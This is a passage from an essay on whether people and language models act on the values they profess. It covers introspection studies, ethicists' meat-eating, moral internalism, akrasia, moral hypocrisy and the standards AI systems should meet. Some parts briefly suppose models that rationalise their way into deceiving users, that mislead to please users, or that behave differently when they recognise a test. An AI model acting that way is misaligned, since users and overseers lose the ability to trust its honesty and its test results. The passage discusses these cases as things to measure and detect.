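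The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. Suppose Nora gives kitchens a weight of .6 and quiet a weight of .2. If one home's kitchen is a point better and the other home is two points quieter, the first home scores .6 − .4 = .2 higher, so she should choose it. A computer can work backwards from 100 such choices to find the weights that best fit them. Since the researchers varied the features themselves, those weights show what influenced her. The calculation also allowed for shortcuts, such as considering only the most important feature.

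For each person, the researchers then calculated the correlation between reported and actual weights across the nine features. The correlation averaged .80 in one study of homes and .86 in another. In a third study, people chose between real movies, knowing they would have to watch the trailer of one they had picked, and the average was .57. Many people had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people, the averages were still .75, .82 and .52. People were less accurate in describing the shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination, compared with the roughly 17% expected from guessing.

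To find out whether people were just inferring their weights from their choices, Morris and colleagues showed one person's choices to another and paid the second person for accuracy. The observers' correlations averaged only about .63 for homes and .32 for movies. Nisbett and Wilson had asked for this comparison, and here people knew more about themselves than an outsider could work out. The result surprised specialists, since 147 decision researchers and other experts had predicted an average correlation of .44 for people's own reports about homes, and only three had guessed as high as .80.

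People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about how well they understood themselves did not predict it, so people's confidence in their own insight is a poor guide to how accurate they are.

These results do not refute Nisbett and Wilson. Morris and colleagues told people in advance to pay attention to how they chose and listed every relevant feature on the screen, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no reason to think about where the stockings lay on the table. People seem to know fairly well how they weighed the things they considered, and much less about influences they never considered. Moral choices often involve both kinds of influence. Nora may know exactly how much the price and the animals mattered to her at the counter, but not know that she orders meat more often when her boss is in the queue.

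### Reasons that come after the act

A reason that someone invents after the act may still guide what she does next. Suppose Nora turns down a plate of lamb because she can't stand the smell. When her friend asks why, she says, and believes, that it is because of the animals. He asks about her leather shoes. She has no good answer, and the next pair she buys is canvas. Concern for animals led her to choose canvas, even though it wasn't why she refused the lamb. By giving a general reason, she committed herself to applying it in other cases, and her friend could hold her to that.

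This argument describes what can happen, but no study covered here has tracked whether an invented reason leads to later conduct of that kind. Strandberg and colleagues' experiments come closest, but they measured opinions rather than conduct. Their participants became a little more committed to views that a tablet had assigned to them. The same process is dangerous because it could commit Nora to a bad principle as easily as to a good one.

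A person's endorsement of a value can be true even when she is wrong about what caused her behavior. "I care about honesty" can be true when "I told him the truth because I care about honesty" is false. Suppose someone tells the truth because she is too tired to make up a story, but wrongly credits her principles. If she gives up a promotion the next week to avoid a lie, we would still say that she values honesty.

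It would be unfair to treat one mistaken explanation of an AI's behavior as proof that it endorses nothing, since we don't apply that rule to people. But an AI's explanations, like Tom's, can't establish that a value is among its real reasons. A better test for both is to change what the stated reason is about, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behavior changes accordingly, as with putting chicken stock in Tom's curry. If researchers do ask a model for its reasons, the fair human comparison depends on the question. People can often say how they weighed the features of two homes, but almost nobody noticed that the position of the stockings affected their choice.

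## Deciding whether failing to act on a value shows that it is not held

If Tom reads the notice about the chicken stock and keeps ordering the curry for a month, his conviction probably no longer governs what he orders. That alone doesn't show that he has lost the conviction or never had it. He might have been insincere all along, he might be weak, or he might care about animals and be failing to live up to it. One of the best-documented cases of this kind concerns professional ethicists.

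### Ethics professors at dinner

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. They asked how morally good or bad it is to eat the meat of mammals regularly, and whether the professors had eaten any at their last evening meal. These are the results from a draft of the paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011):

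| | Ethics professors | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called regularly eating meat bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average meals with meat per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Ate no meat at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors in other fields to call eating meat bad, but the difference in how many had eaten it the night before could be due to chance. The two groups differ more clearly in how many meat meals they reported eating per week, but people seem to have rounded those numbers down. Of those who reported one meat meal a week, 21% had eaten meat the previous evening. Even if they ate meat only in the evening, only about 14%, or one in seven, should have done so.

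Ethicists who called eating meat bad were about half as likely as other ethicists to have eaten it at dinner the night before (27% compared with 52%). Among professors in other fields, the figures were 23% and 51%. At those rates, 34% of ethicists would have eaten meat (.60 × 23 + .40 × 51), close to the actual 37%. Ethicists' opinions were therefore about as closely related to what they ate as other professors' opinions were. An opinion that only changes each person's odds can't produce a large difference between groups, and this survey was barely big enough to detect the 11-point difference these rates imply. The survey also can't show whether people ate less meat because they disapproved of it, or disapproved because they ate little.

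Some of the ethicists who objected to meat and ate it anyway may not have failed to live up to their values. On average, the ethicists rated regularly eating meat 4.0 on a scale where 1 meant very bad and 5 meant neutral. A professor could think the regular practice slightly bad and still eat a pork chop with a fairly clear conscience. None of the twelve respondents who rated it "very morally bad" reported eating meat the night before.

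Widespread insincerity is also unlikely, because answers that people gave only for show should have had little relation to what they ate for dinner. The professors' opinions about email look more suspicious. More than four-fifths of each group said it is bad not to reply consistently to students. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students. Those who had called not replying bad answered 63%, and the others 61%. Yet this opinion correlated .26 with how often professors said they replied, and .38 among ethicists. The opinion seems to have influenced how they described themselves more than what they did, although three emails are not many and some professors may have ignored names they didn't recognize.

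From this and similar studies, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, concluded that ethicists behave no better on average than other professors, which challenges the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral conduct. Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, found an exception in a later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists there judged eating meat more strictly than other professors did, and also reported behaving accordingly. The students who bought less meat after a class on the subject are another reason not to assume that the American result holds generally.

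Schwitzgebel has since suggested that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, rather than simply good. On this view, an ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may lower her opinion of herself and her colleagues but keep eating it. She would not be insincere, and she would not exactly be weak-willed either, because she never aimed to do what she judged best.

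### Whether a moral judgment has to motivate

If someone says that eating meat is wrong but shows no inclination to avoid it, we are likely to doubt that she means it, as Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011) point out in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*. Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists think moral judgments usually motivate people, but only with the help of something else, such as sympathy or a desire to be moral.

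In 1952, R. M. Hare defended an especially strong connection between moral judgment and action. He thought that a moral judgment commits a person to a command addressed to herself. In a passage quoted in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism* (Milevski, 2016), he calls it a tautology that nobody can sincerely assent to such a command and then fail to carry it out when the occasion comes, if she is physically and psychologically able to. On this view, when Nora orders the burger, either she doesn't sincerely think it wrong or she can't help herself.

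Milevski defends a weaker view, called unconditional internalism. On this view, a person who sincerely judges that an act is the best one open to her must have some motivation to do it, whatever her state of mind, but she may still not do it. Many internalists think even this is too strong, because depression or exhaustion seems able to remove the motivation without changing the judgment. They say the judgment guarantees motivation only under certain conditions.

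Michael Smith's condition, in 1994, was practical rationality. He argued that motivation reliably follows changes in judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates this with Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic. When a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible, we would expect her to stop. Smith thought that externalists could explain this only by attributing to her a general desire to do whatever is right. He called such a desire a "fetish", because a good person cares directly about things such as fairness and her friends' welfare. Externalists reply that a good person can care about these things and also about doing right, which seems correct.

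Other internalists claim only that moral judgments motivate people whose psychology is normal. They regard a moral judgment as a disposition to act, which may have no effect in abnormal circumstances, just as a match is disposed to light but won't when wet.

### People who seem to judge without caring

Externalists have tried to describe people who make sincere moral judgments that do not move them at all. David Brink's example, from the 1980s, is the amoralist, who recognizes what morality requires and is indifferent to it. Internalists usually answer that the amoralist doesn't understand moral words, or uses them in what Hare called an "inverted commas" sense. In that sense, calling stealing "wrong" means only that other people consider it wrong.

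Researchers disagree about whether psychopaths are real amoralists. Milevski argues that many of them have a poor grasp of moral concepts, citing studies in which they had trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventions. Others have concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong and don't care. Most of the laypeople whom Shaun Nichols surveyed thought that a psychopath could understand moral requirements without being motivated by them. That counts against the claim that internalism is built into everyone's ordinary concept of a moral judgment.

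In a 1999 example from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, Virginia tries to persuade a cynic called Patrick to help victims of political persecution. He agrees that helping would be right but says he couldn't care less. Svavarsdóttir argues that anyone who rules out the obvious explanation, that Patrick believes helping is right and doesn't care, has to justify doing so without assuming that internalism is true.

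Johnson (2001) replies by pointing to Virginia, who keeps telling Patrick how wicked the persecution is even though she can see that he has no wish to be moral. Johnson thinks this makes sense only if Virginia takes moral considerations to have motivating force of their own. But Virginia may simply hope that details of the cruelty will make Patrick feel pity, and an externalist can accept that pity would move him.

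Wallace (2001) offers a more useful reply by distinguishing two versions of Patrick. The first accepts that his obligation gives him a strong reason to help but is too depressed to care, so he is irrational by his own standards. The second agrees that helping is morally right but doesn't think this gives him any reason to do it. In the terms used here, only the first Patrick endorses the value, because endorsing a value includes claiming that it is worth acting on. Someone who wants to know what a person or a language model endorses therefore has to ask both whether an act is wrong and whether that is a reason not to do it.

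The depressed Patrick resembles a case that Michael Stocker described in 1979, when he argued that illness, tiredness or despair can take away a person's desire for things she still sees as good. Internalists who require rationality or normal psychology can accept this, since the dejected person does not meet that condition. Unconditional internalists must say that some motivation remains. Michael Cholbi has defended them by arguing that real depression does not remove moral motivation in the way the example assumes.

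A healthy person who has stopped caring is harder to explain. Suppose a woman spends 20 years helping the poor, decides she has done enough, and loses all motivation to continue, but still thinks she ought to. Some internalists allow for her case by requiring only that related judgments motivate someone, such as her own earlier judgments or those of her community. But this concedes that a person can sincerely make a moral judgment that does not motivate her at all now. The communal version would even allow a language model with no motivation to make moral judgments, provided it counts as part of a community whose members are motivated by theirs.

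Adina Roskies argued that some patients with brain damage are real counterexamples. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she discusses people with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps connect thought with emotion. They reason normally about moral questions and give ordinary answers, but often behave badly in everyday life. They also lack the small changes in skin conductance that other people show in response to emotionally charged pictures and events. Roskies took this as evidence that the patients' moral judgments don't motivate them.

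Internalists have replied that these patients lack moral concepts, repeat other people's opinions, or are motivated after all. Cholbi suggested that they reason from moral claims without believing them. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that this can't explain how they respond to direct questions. A person can reason that if slavery is wrong, selling people is wrong too, without believing either claim, but she has to take a position to answer "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" Roskies also compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories of facts but keep many old ones. On her account, the patients' frontal damage leaves their existing moral beliefs intact but cuts the connection between those beliefs and motivation.

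She makes a good case that the patients have moral beliefs, but her evidence that they have no moral motivation is weaker. Skin conductance measures arousal, and a person can be slightly motivated without sweating. The patients could also fail to behave well despite having some motivation to do so.

### The difference between losing and having no influence

That last point applies to Nora and her burger too. A person is motivated to do something if she has some tendency to do it, even if a stronger tendency overrides it. Since most internalists require only some motivation, they can accept that people often act against their moral judgments. So even if internalism is true, a gap between someone's words and her behavior does not refute her claim to hold a value.

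Milevski says that to refute unconditional internalism, externalists need someone who understands moral concepts and judges sincerely but has no motivation at all to act accordingly. He adds that nobody yet has a reliable way to establish that motivation is completely absent. This makes internalism hard to refute, but it would also make it hard to refute a man who lies at every opportunity and says he values honesty and felt some motivation to be honest each time. For practical purposes, we need a test of whether someone holds a value that this man could fail.

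A weak motive is easiest to detect when little opposes it, since an attitude's effect is hard to see when the act is very hard to do. Suppose Nora likes a vegetarian dish and a burger equally, they cost the same, and her concern for animals raises her chance of choosing the vegetarian dish from 50% to 55%.

Even that difference is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding it, a researcher would need about 1,560 choices in which animals were at stake and another 1,560 similar choices in which they were not. At one lunch a day, this would take Nora more than eight years. With only 50 choices of each kind, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, so finding no effect would be very weak evidence that there is none. A language model can make thousands of such choices quickly, so weak influences are much easier to test for in models than in people.

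Enough data can show that a value has too little influence to matter, though no amount can show that it has exactly none. If Nora says she cares about animals, her eating one burger is weak evidence against that claim. The evidence would be much stronger if her concern made no detectable difference on many occasions, including when acting on it would have been easy, when she had just been thinking about animals, and when she believed that nobody would find out what she did.

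### Acting against one's own judgment

Suppose that Nora's concern does pull at her in the canteen. She orders the burger anyway, thinking as she does so that she ought to have the curry. If she acts freely and intentionally, this is akrasia, the Greek name for acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Plato's Socrates denied that it ever happens. In 1970 the philosopher Donald Davidson explained why it is puzzling, using three claims that each seem true:

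1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will do the first if she intentionally does either of them.
2. If she judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes intentionally do one thing while believing that they could do another and judging that the other would be better.

The first two claims imply that if Nora judges the curry better and intentionally orders either dish, she will order the curry. The third claim is that people like her sometimes order the burger.

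Davidson's solution was that "judges" has two meanings. Nora's judgment that the curry is better is relative to all the reasons she has considered. Similarly, someone can judge that rain is likely given the clouds without being logically committed to saying outright that it will rain. Nora's judgment that the burger is better is outright, and outright judgments lead directly to action. The first two claims are about outright judgments, while akrasia conflicts with the judgment relative to all her reasons, so there is no contradiction. Nora is still irrational, because she ought to do what her reasons, taken together, favor.

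Davidson also pointed out that akrasia need not involve temptation overcoming duty. In his example, a man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes his teeth anyway.

On Davidson's account, Nora can sincerely judge that her reasons favor the curry and still order the burger. But the account also implies that she can't outright judge the curry better at the moment she freely chooses the burger, and many people would say they have done exactly that. Others deny that people always want most what they judge best. Tenenbaum (1999), in *The Judgment of a Weak Will*, objects that this makes it hard to explain how people act freely when they go against their better judgment, or how they differ from people under a compulsion.

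In 1977 Gary Watson doubted the usual distinction between weakness and compulsion, which is that a weak person could have resisted her desire and a compulsive person could not. If the weak person didn't resist because she decided it wasn't worth the effort, she seems to have changed her judgment, so she was not acting against it. If she tried as hard as she could and failed, she was unable to resist, just like the compulsive person. Watson concluded that the difference depends on the skills of self-control we expect people to have. A weak person gives in to a desire that someone with normal self-control would have resisted, while a compulsive desire is too strong for even normal self-control to resist.

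If Watson is right, we blame Nora less for what she did at the counter than for not having developed ordinary self-control. Her single failure then matters less than whether she does anything about it afterwards, such as choosing her lunch before she is hungry. But his argument may be too quick. A person might be able to try harder, think she should, and still not do it. That would also be akrasia, and Watson hasn't shown that it is impossible.

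Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is different from akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment about what to do. He defined weakness of will as too readily giving up a resolution made to resist temptation. Suppose that Tom resolves to eat no meat in January. On the 12th he smells bacon, persuades himself that one sandwich can't hurt any animal, and eats it. He acts on his judgment at that moment, so he isn't akratic, but he is weak-willed. His sister thinks that she ought to give up meat but has never resolved to. When she eats bacon, she is akratic but not, in Holton's sense, weak-willed.

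A survey of people's opinions taken just before they act would miss Tom's failure, because his opinion would match his behavior. The same could happen with a language model that professes honesty, then accepts a user's argument for an exception and deceives someone. Askell and colleagues worry about this sort of failure, in which an agent rationalizes its values away. To detect it, researchers need to record the model's judgment before the pressure begins and check whether the argument that changed it was any good.

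### Conduct better than the professed value

Acting against one's judgment is not always a fault. Nomy Arpaly's best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has been taught that helping a slave escape is stealing, and he believes he ought to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it, and he thinks badly of himself for failing.

Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because he acts for a good moral reason that his explicit opinions leave out. While traveling with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a person much like himself, and he responds to that even though he can't state it as a principle. He would deserve less credit if his kindness were only squeamishness. Some of LaPiere's hosts may have been a little like Huck if they sincerely thought they should refuse Chinese guests and then found they couldn't turn away two pleasant people.

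Cases like Huck's complicate any standard that rewards acting on professed values. If Huck had acted on the values he endorsed, he would have been more consistent, but Jim would have gone back to slavery. Measuring how far endorsements govern conduct therefore doesn't show how good the conduct is, and researchers have to assess that separately.

### Judging something good and valuing it

Most people think opera, monasteries and marathon running are good things, but most don't devote effort to all three. Valuing something takes more than judging it good. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves believing it to be worthwhile, treating it as a source of reasons for one's own actions, and being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it. An opera lover, unlike someone who merely thinks opera is good, is upset when the opera house closes.

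Desires also show in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire notes that someone who wants tea will typically make a cup, feel the urge for one if she can't have it, and find her thoughts returning to it. Valuing something is more than desiring it, but we can look for similar signs. Suppose Nora eats the burger and then feels bad, tries again on Monday, notices when a recipe contains gelatin, and gives up a pair of shoes she likes because they are leather. She values animals' welfare but fails to act on it at lunch. If she does none of this, she may judge that sparing animals is good without valuing it herself, as some people judge that opera is good without caring about it.

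Regret, attention and effort are not equally reliable signs that someone holds a value. Regret is easy, and Nora may find it more pleasant than giving up burgers. Attention is harder to fake over a long period, and effort is the most convincing sign because it requires some sacrifice even when it fails. An apology from a language model is only more text, so it is better evidence if the model corrects its mistake and works harder to avoid the next one.

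### Holding an attitude in part

We might still want to know whether Nora really thinks that eating meat is wrong. Schwitzgebel argues that such questions often have no yes-or-no answer. In his view, to have an attitude is to be disposed to act, feel and think in a certain pattern, and someone who fits only part of the pattern is somewhere between having the attitude and lacking it.

Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. She has studied the evidence and would defend her conclusion. Yet on the first day of class, the Black students seem less bright to her, and she is more surprised when one of them makes a clever remark than when another student does. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to say simply that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. He thinks an accurate description would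 specify which parts of the pattern she fits.

Tamar Gendler proposed that people like Juliet fully hold the belief they profess, but also have an automatic response that conflicts with it, which Gendler calls an "alief". This account fits cases where a person rejects her own reaction as soon as she notices it. It fits less well when the reactions guide years of grades and recommendations, because the professed belief then does very little of what beliefs normally do.

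Schwitzgebel's approach fits the ethics professors who call meat bad and sometimes eat it. It also means we don't have to decide how many burgers Nora can eat before she no longer holds her conviction. But describing a person's dispositions doesn't explain why she has them. A weak-willed person and a hypocrite can both praise fairness and then behave unfairly, and we usually want to treat them differently.

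### Wanting to look moral

Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied this difference in experiments published in 1997. They had students assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to another participant, who didn't really exist. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. When the researchers left the choice entirely to the students, most took the better task, though hardly any of them thought this was the most moral way to decide.

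In another experiment, the researchers supplied a coin and mentioned that most people thought flipping it was the fairest way to assign the tasks. Ten of the 20 students flipped it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task, the same share as among the students who did not flip it. If all ten had obeyed a fair coin, the chance of nine or more winning the better task would have been about 1%. On average, five should have lost, so about four probably lost and took the better task anyway. The students who flipped the coin also rated their decision as more moral than the others rated theirs.

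Batson concluded that many people want to appear moral, to themselves as well as to others, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. Students who scored higher on questionnaires about moral responsibility were more likely to flip the coin, but those who flipped it were no more likely to give the better task away. Similarly, the professors' opinions about email predicted what they said about themselves better than what they did.

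Weakness could produce the same results. A student might flip the coin intending to obey it, lose, and find the raffle tickets too tempting. In a later experiment, students decided in front of a mirror, which tends to make people more aware of their own standards. Those who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task about half the time. Fairness evidently had some influence on them once it was hard to ignore, although a person who wants to look fair to herself would also find it harder to cheat in front of a mirror.

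The choices people make before they know the result would better distinguish those who value fairness but fail to act on it from those who only want to look fair. A student who wants a fair outcome but fears her own weakness has a reason to let someone else flip the coin and announce the result, while a student who only wants to look fair has a reason to flip it herself. Researchers could offer a language model a similar choice between a procedure that would expose a dishonest answer and one that would only make its answer look careful.

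## Choosing how high to set the standard for an AI

After running all these tests on a language model that professes honesty, researchers still have to decide whether the results are good enough. One option is parity, which requires a model's endorsements to govern its conduct at least as well as people's govern theirs, measured in the same way. There are also arguments for holding a model to a higher or lower standard than people.

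### The argument for parity

Someone who accepts that Nora values animals' welfare can't deny that a model holds a value just because its behavior matches what it says it values as loosely as people's behavior does. This argument requires only that we apply the same standard to people and models. It removes one objection to saying that the model values something, but doesn't show that it does.

A critic could stay consistent by denying that Nora values animals' welfare either. In practice, critics are more likely to compare the model with an imaginary Nora who never orders the burger. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of mistake "anthropofabulation", which means defining a mental capacity by human performance while exaggerating how well people typically perform.

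Buckner was writing about animals, and his main example is theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees have had some success in responding to what others can see when competing, but have largely failed when cooperating. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues concluded that chimpanzees lack theory of mind, which in their view requires abstract reasoning about mental states across very different situations. But Povinelli also conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most of their everyday dealings with one another, so his definition leaves out much of human social life as well.

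Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who complained that philosophers explained thinking in ways that ruled out children and ordinary people as well as animals. Buckner concludes that researchers should be equally skeptical of humans and animals, allow for differences in their experience, and set the criterion at what people typically do, not the best they can do. He does not discuss values, but the same reasoning counts against requiring people to be honest whenever it matters before we say they value honesty, since hardly anyone would meet that standard.

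*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers examine machines' scores skeptically but pay little attention to how they chose and scored the human equivalent. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while ignoring people's mistakes. Critics who count a model's slips against its knowledge of grammar need to do the same for people or give a reason for the difference.

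Buckner points out that an argument flawed by anthropofabulation can still reach a true conclusion. He also allows that the right place to draw the line depends on what researchers want to explain. His principle helps us decide what "valuing" means, but a hospital can't use it to determine how honest a model must be before doctors rely on the model.

### Making the comparison fair

Even people who accept parity can compare humans and machines badly. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a creature knows from what it manages to show. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know that unsupported objects should fall. A fair test can also confirm a difference. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language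 in case only its vocal tract prevented it from speaking, and it still failed to learn the grammar.

Firestone recommends three ways to make such comparisons fairer, all of which could be adapted to values:

- Give the machine human limitations. A researcher could ask a model what it intends, then give it hours of unrelated work before the occasion arises, as happens to people.
- Give people the machine's limitations. In one experiment, people who had to label meaningless patterns using only a machine's fixed list of labels agreed with its odd answers more often than chance would predict. People in a study of honesty could likewise answer in text, from the same options as the model.
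- Change the task to suit each of them. Psychologists reward rodents with water, children with stickers and adults with money. Losing a free afternoon costs Nora something but costs a model nothing, so a model's test needs a different cost, such as failing at its assigned task. It is hard to say when two such different costs are equal.

Unequal preparation can reverse the result of a comparison between people and AI. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people did better than language models at sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

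Firestone's distinction is less helpful for values than for knowledge, though. A student who panics in an algebra exam may still know algebra, but someone who panics and lies in every difficult conversation has a weaker claim to value honesty, because valuing honesty partly means tending to be honest. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

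Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, focus mainly on cognitive abilities and leave a full account of tendencies to later work. They propose giving an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same tasks, instructions and tools, then reporting the percentage of adults the system outperforms. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, warn that "human level" means little when the humans are whoever was easiest to recruit, such as graduate students. They too want to compare AI systems with the whole range of human performance instead of a single average.

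The range matters because we credit some people with a value even though they act on it less consistently than the average person. Suppose a model acts on its professed honesty more consistently than 20% of people do, but less consistently than average. Unless we are prepared to say that one person in five doesn't value honesty, the model passes the test for valuing it. The argument from consistency therefore doesn't require a model to match the average person.

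*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people were in a human baseline, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the AI's. If there was no baseline, developers have to explain why. Most of the human correlations between professed attitudes and conduct would make a poor baseline by these criteria, because they concern exercise, diet and condom use, which don't apply to models. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) came closer to a suitable baseline in *Knowing But Not Doing*, where they gave ten models and 55 people the same questionnaire and the same requests for advice. Professed values correlated with the values expressed in their choices at .4 for people and .3 for models. If the standard is parity with humans, there is little reason to treat those two figures very differently.

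### Arguments for demanding more

The case made here for a stricter standard is mostly an inference from the human evidence. People act inconsistently with their values for familiar reasons, such as habit, effort, expense, temptation and forgetting. These reasons don't excuse inconsistency in a model that isn't subject to them.

Forgetting may explain much of the gap between what people intend and what they do. In Sheeran's review, 47 of every 100 people who intended to act did not, and in one study 70% of those who had failed to act said they had forgotten. If both figures applied to the same behavior, about 33 of the 47 would have forgotten and 14 would have failed for other reasons. A model that still has its stated intention in its context window has no obvious way to forget it, so the comparable human failure rate might be closer to 14% than 47%. It would probably be somewhat higher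 than 14%, since some of those who forgot would have failed for another reason even if they had remembered.

But models have their own causes of failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe models that fail because the test requires an irrelevant skill, because they can't do enough computation before answering, or because one learned mechanism interferes with another. A model trained to please its users may also face something like temptation. Researchers can test a proposed excuse by removing the supposed cause. For example, if a model misleads users when it has to answer at once, haste is a plausible explanation only if the model stops misleading them when it can reason first.

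A second argument is that developers can directly train a model to profess a value. Suppose that 95% of people who value honesty say so, and 60% of those who don't value it also say so. Hearing someone say so multiplies the odds that they value honesty by .95/.60, or about 1.6. If a developer has trained a model to say it values honesty 99% of the time, whether or not it does, hearing the model say so doesn't change the odds. The difference between models and people is one of degree, since parents also teach children to say that honesty matters.

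This is a good reason to ignore a model's words until its conduct supports them, but it doesn't mean the link between words and conduct has to be stronger than it is in people. Someone who starts with more doubt about a model can reasonably ask for 10,000 observations where 100 would be enough for a person, and still accept a link of the same strength once the observations establish it.

The best argument for demanding more of an AI is that nobody credits Nora with a value because of a correlation alone. We also see her regret and her efforts to do better, and we know that she is built much as we are. A model with the same correlation may offer none of this other evidence, which is a fair reason to be less confident about the model. But a critic who makes this argument is objecting to the missing evidence and no longer claiming that the correlation is too low.

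### The dispute over transparency

Philosophers have similarly argued over whether algorithms should have to explain their decisions more fully than people do. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that the demands on algorithms are often unrealistically high, possibly because we overestimate how transparent people are. A judge, for example, may decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent that supports it, and the written reasons would not reveal this.

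Some psychological research supports their diagnosis. Emma Young (2022) reports on work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to unexplained decisions by algorithms, but not by doctors or judges, because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. As an exception, they would hold AI to a higher standard where it could be much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would be little point in adopting it only to match human performance.

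Other philosophers defend a double standard, using the example of a Lion Air crash that killed 189 people. An automatic system pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor reported the wrong angle. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high, the kind of explanation we accept from people, would not have told them that. These philosophers argue that we can inspect and change an algorithm's design much more easily than a human brain, so we are more responsible for what it does.

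If a developer finds that a model's endorsement of honesty has little effect on its conduct, the developer can retrain it, which nobody can do to Nora. We can therefore reasonably ask developers for models that are more consistent than people. But the fact that a better model could be built doesn't show that the present one values nothing.

### Arguments for demanding less, or something different

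If Nora spent a month in a hospital that served everyone the same meals, her conviction would have no effect on what she ate, but nobody would say she had lost it. A chatbot that professes concern for animals is always in roughly that position, because it doesn't eat or shop. It may also be unable to make up for a failure if it can't remember the conversation in which it failed.

This is a reason to suspend judgment, not to lower the standard. We learn nothing about Nora's conviction from a month of hospital meals, and if we had never seen her eat anywhere else, we would have only her word for it. The excuse also applies to some values more than others, since a chatbot has few opportunities to spare an animal but can be honest or dishonest in almost every answer.

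There is a better case for accepting signs of valuing in an AI that differ from those in humans. Millière and Rathkopf criticize what they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine lacks a capacity if it achieves the same results by a different process. They accept human abilities as a starting point for research, but not as a list of requirements. If valuing honesty required a human nervous system by definition, no experiment could help determine whether a language model values honesty.

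Their argument concerns cognitive abilities, where success at a task is a large part of what researchers want to explain. Valuing may be different, because on Scheffler's account it includes being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to the thing valued. A model might always behave honestly without any such vulnerability. Researchers could reasonably look for a state that has the same effects, such as one that directs the model's attention to threats to honesty and makes it persist in correcting them. Whether that would be enough depends on whether the feeling itself is part of valuing, which researchers can't settle by measuring conduct.

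### How the purpose changes the standard

A model values honesty at least to some degree if honesty has a real influence on it, enough to show in its conduct when there is little pressure to lie. A model that lies fairly often could meet that standard. But anyone who plans to rely on the model's word needs to know how often it lies, and the fact that people are inconsistent too doesn't excuse lying often enough to do serious harm.

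A model that deceives people on one occasion in 1,000 is probably more honest than most of its users, but over a million occasions it deceives people 1,000 times. That may be tolerable if each deception exaggerates how good a restaurant is, but not if each one hides a dangerous drug interaction. Parity with humans becomes relevant again when a company is choosing between a model and a human clerk, because the clerk is the realistic alternative. Even then, a thousand clerks will probably make different false entries for different reasons, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all falsify the same kind of record.

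Establishing a low failure rate also takes a lot of testing. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000, this falls to 5% at about 3,000 runs, so a researcher needs about that many runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. After 25 runs without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 11%. These figures assume that the test cases resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it recognizes a test.

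### Choosing a measure

Suppose a model endorses honesty in all of 1,000 runs and acts honestly in 990 of them. Its words and conduct match 99% of the time, but the correlation between them is undefined because its endorsement never varies.

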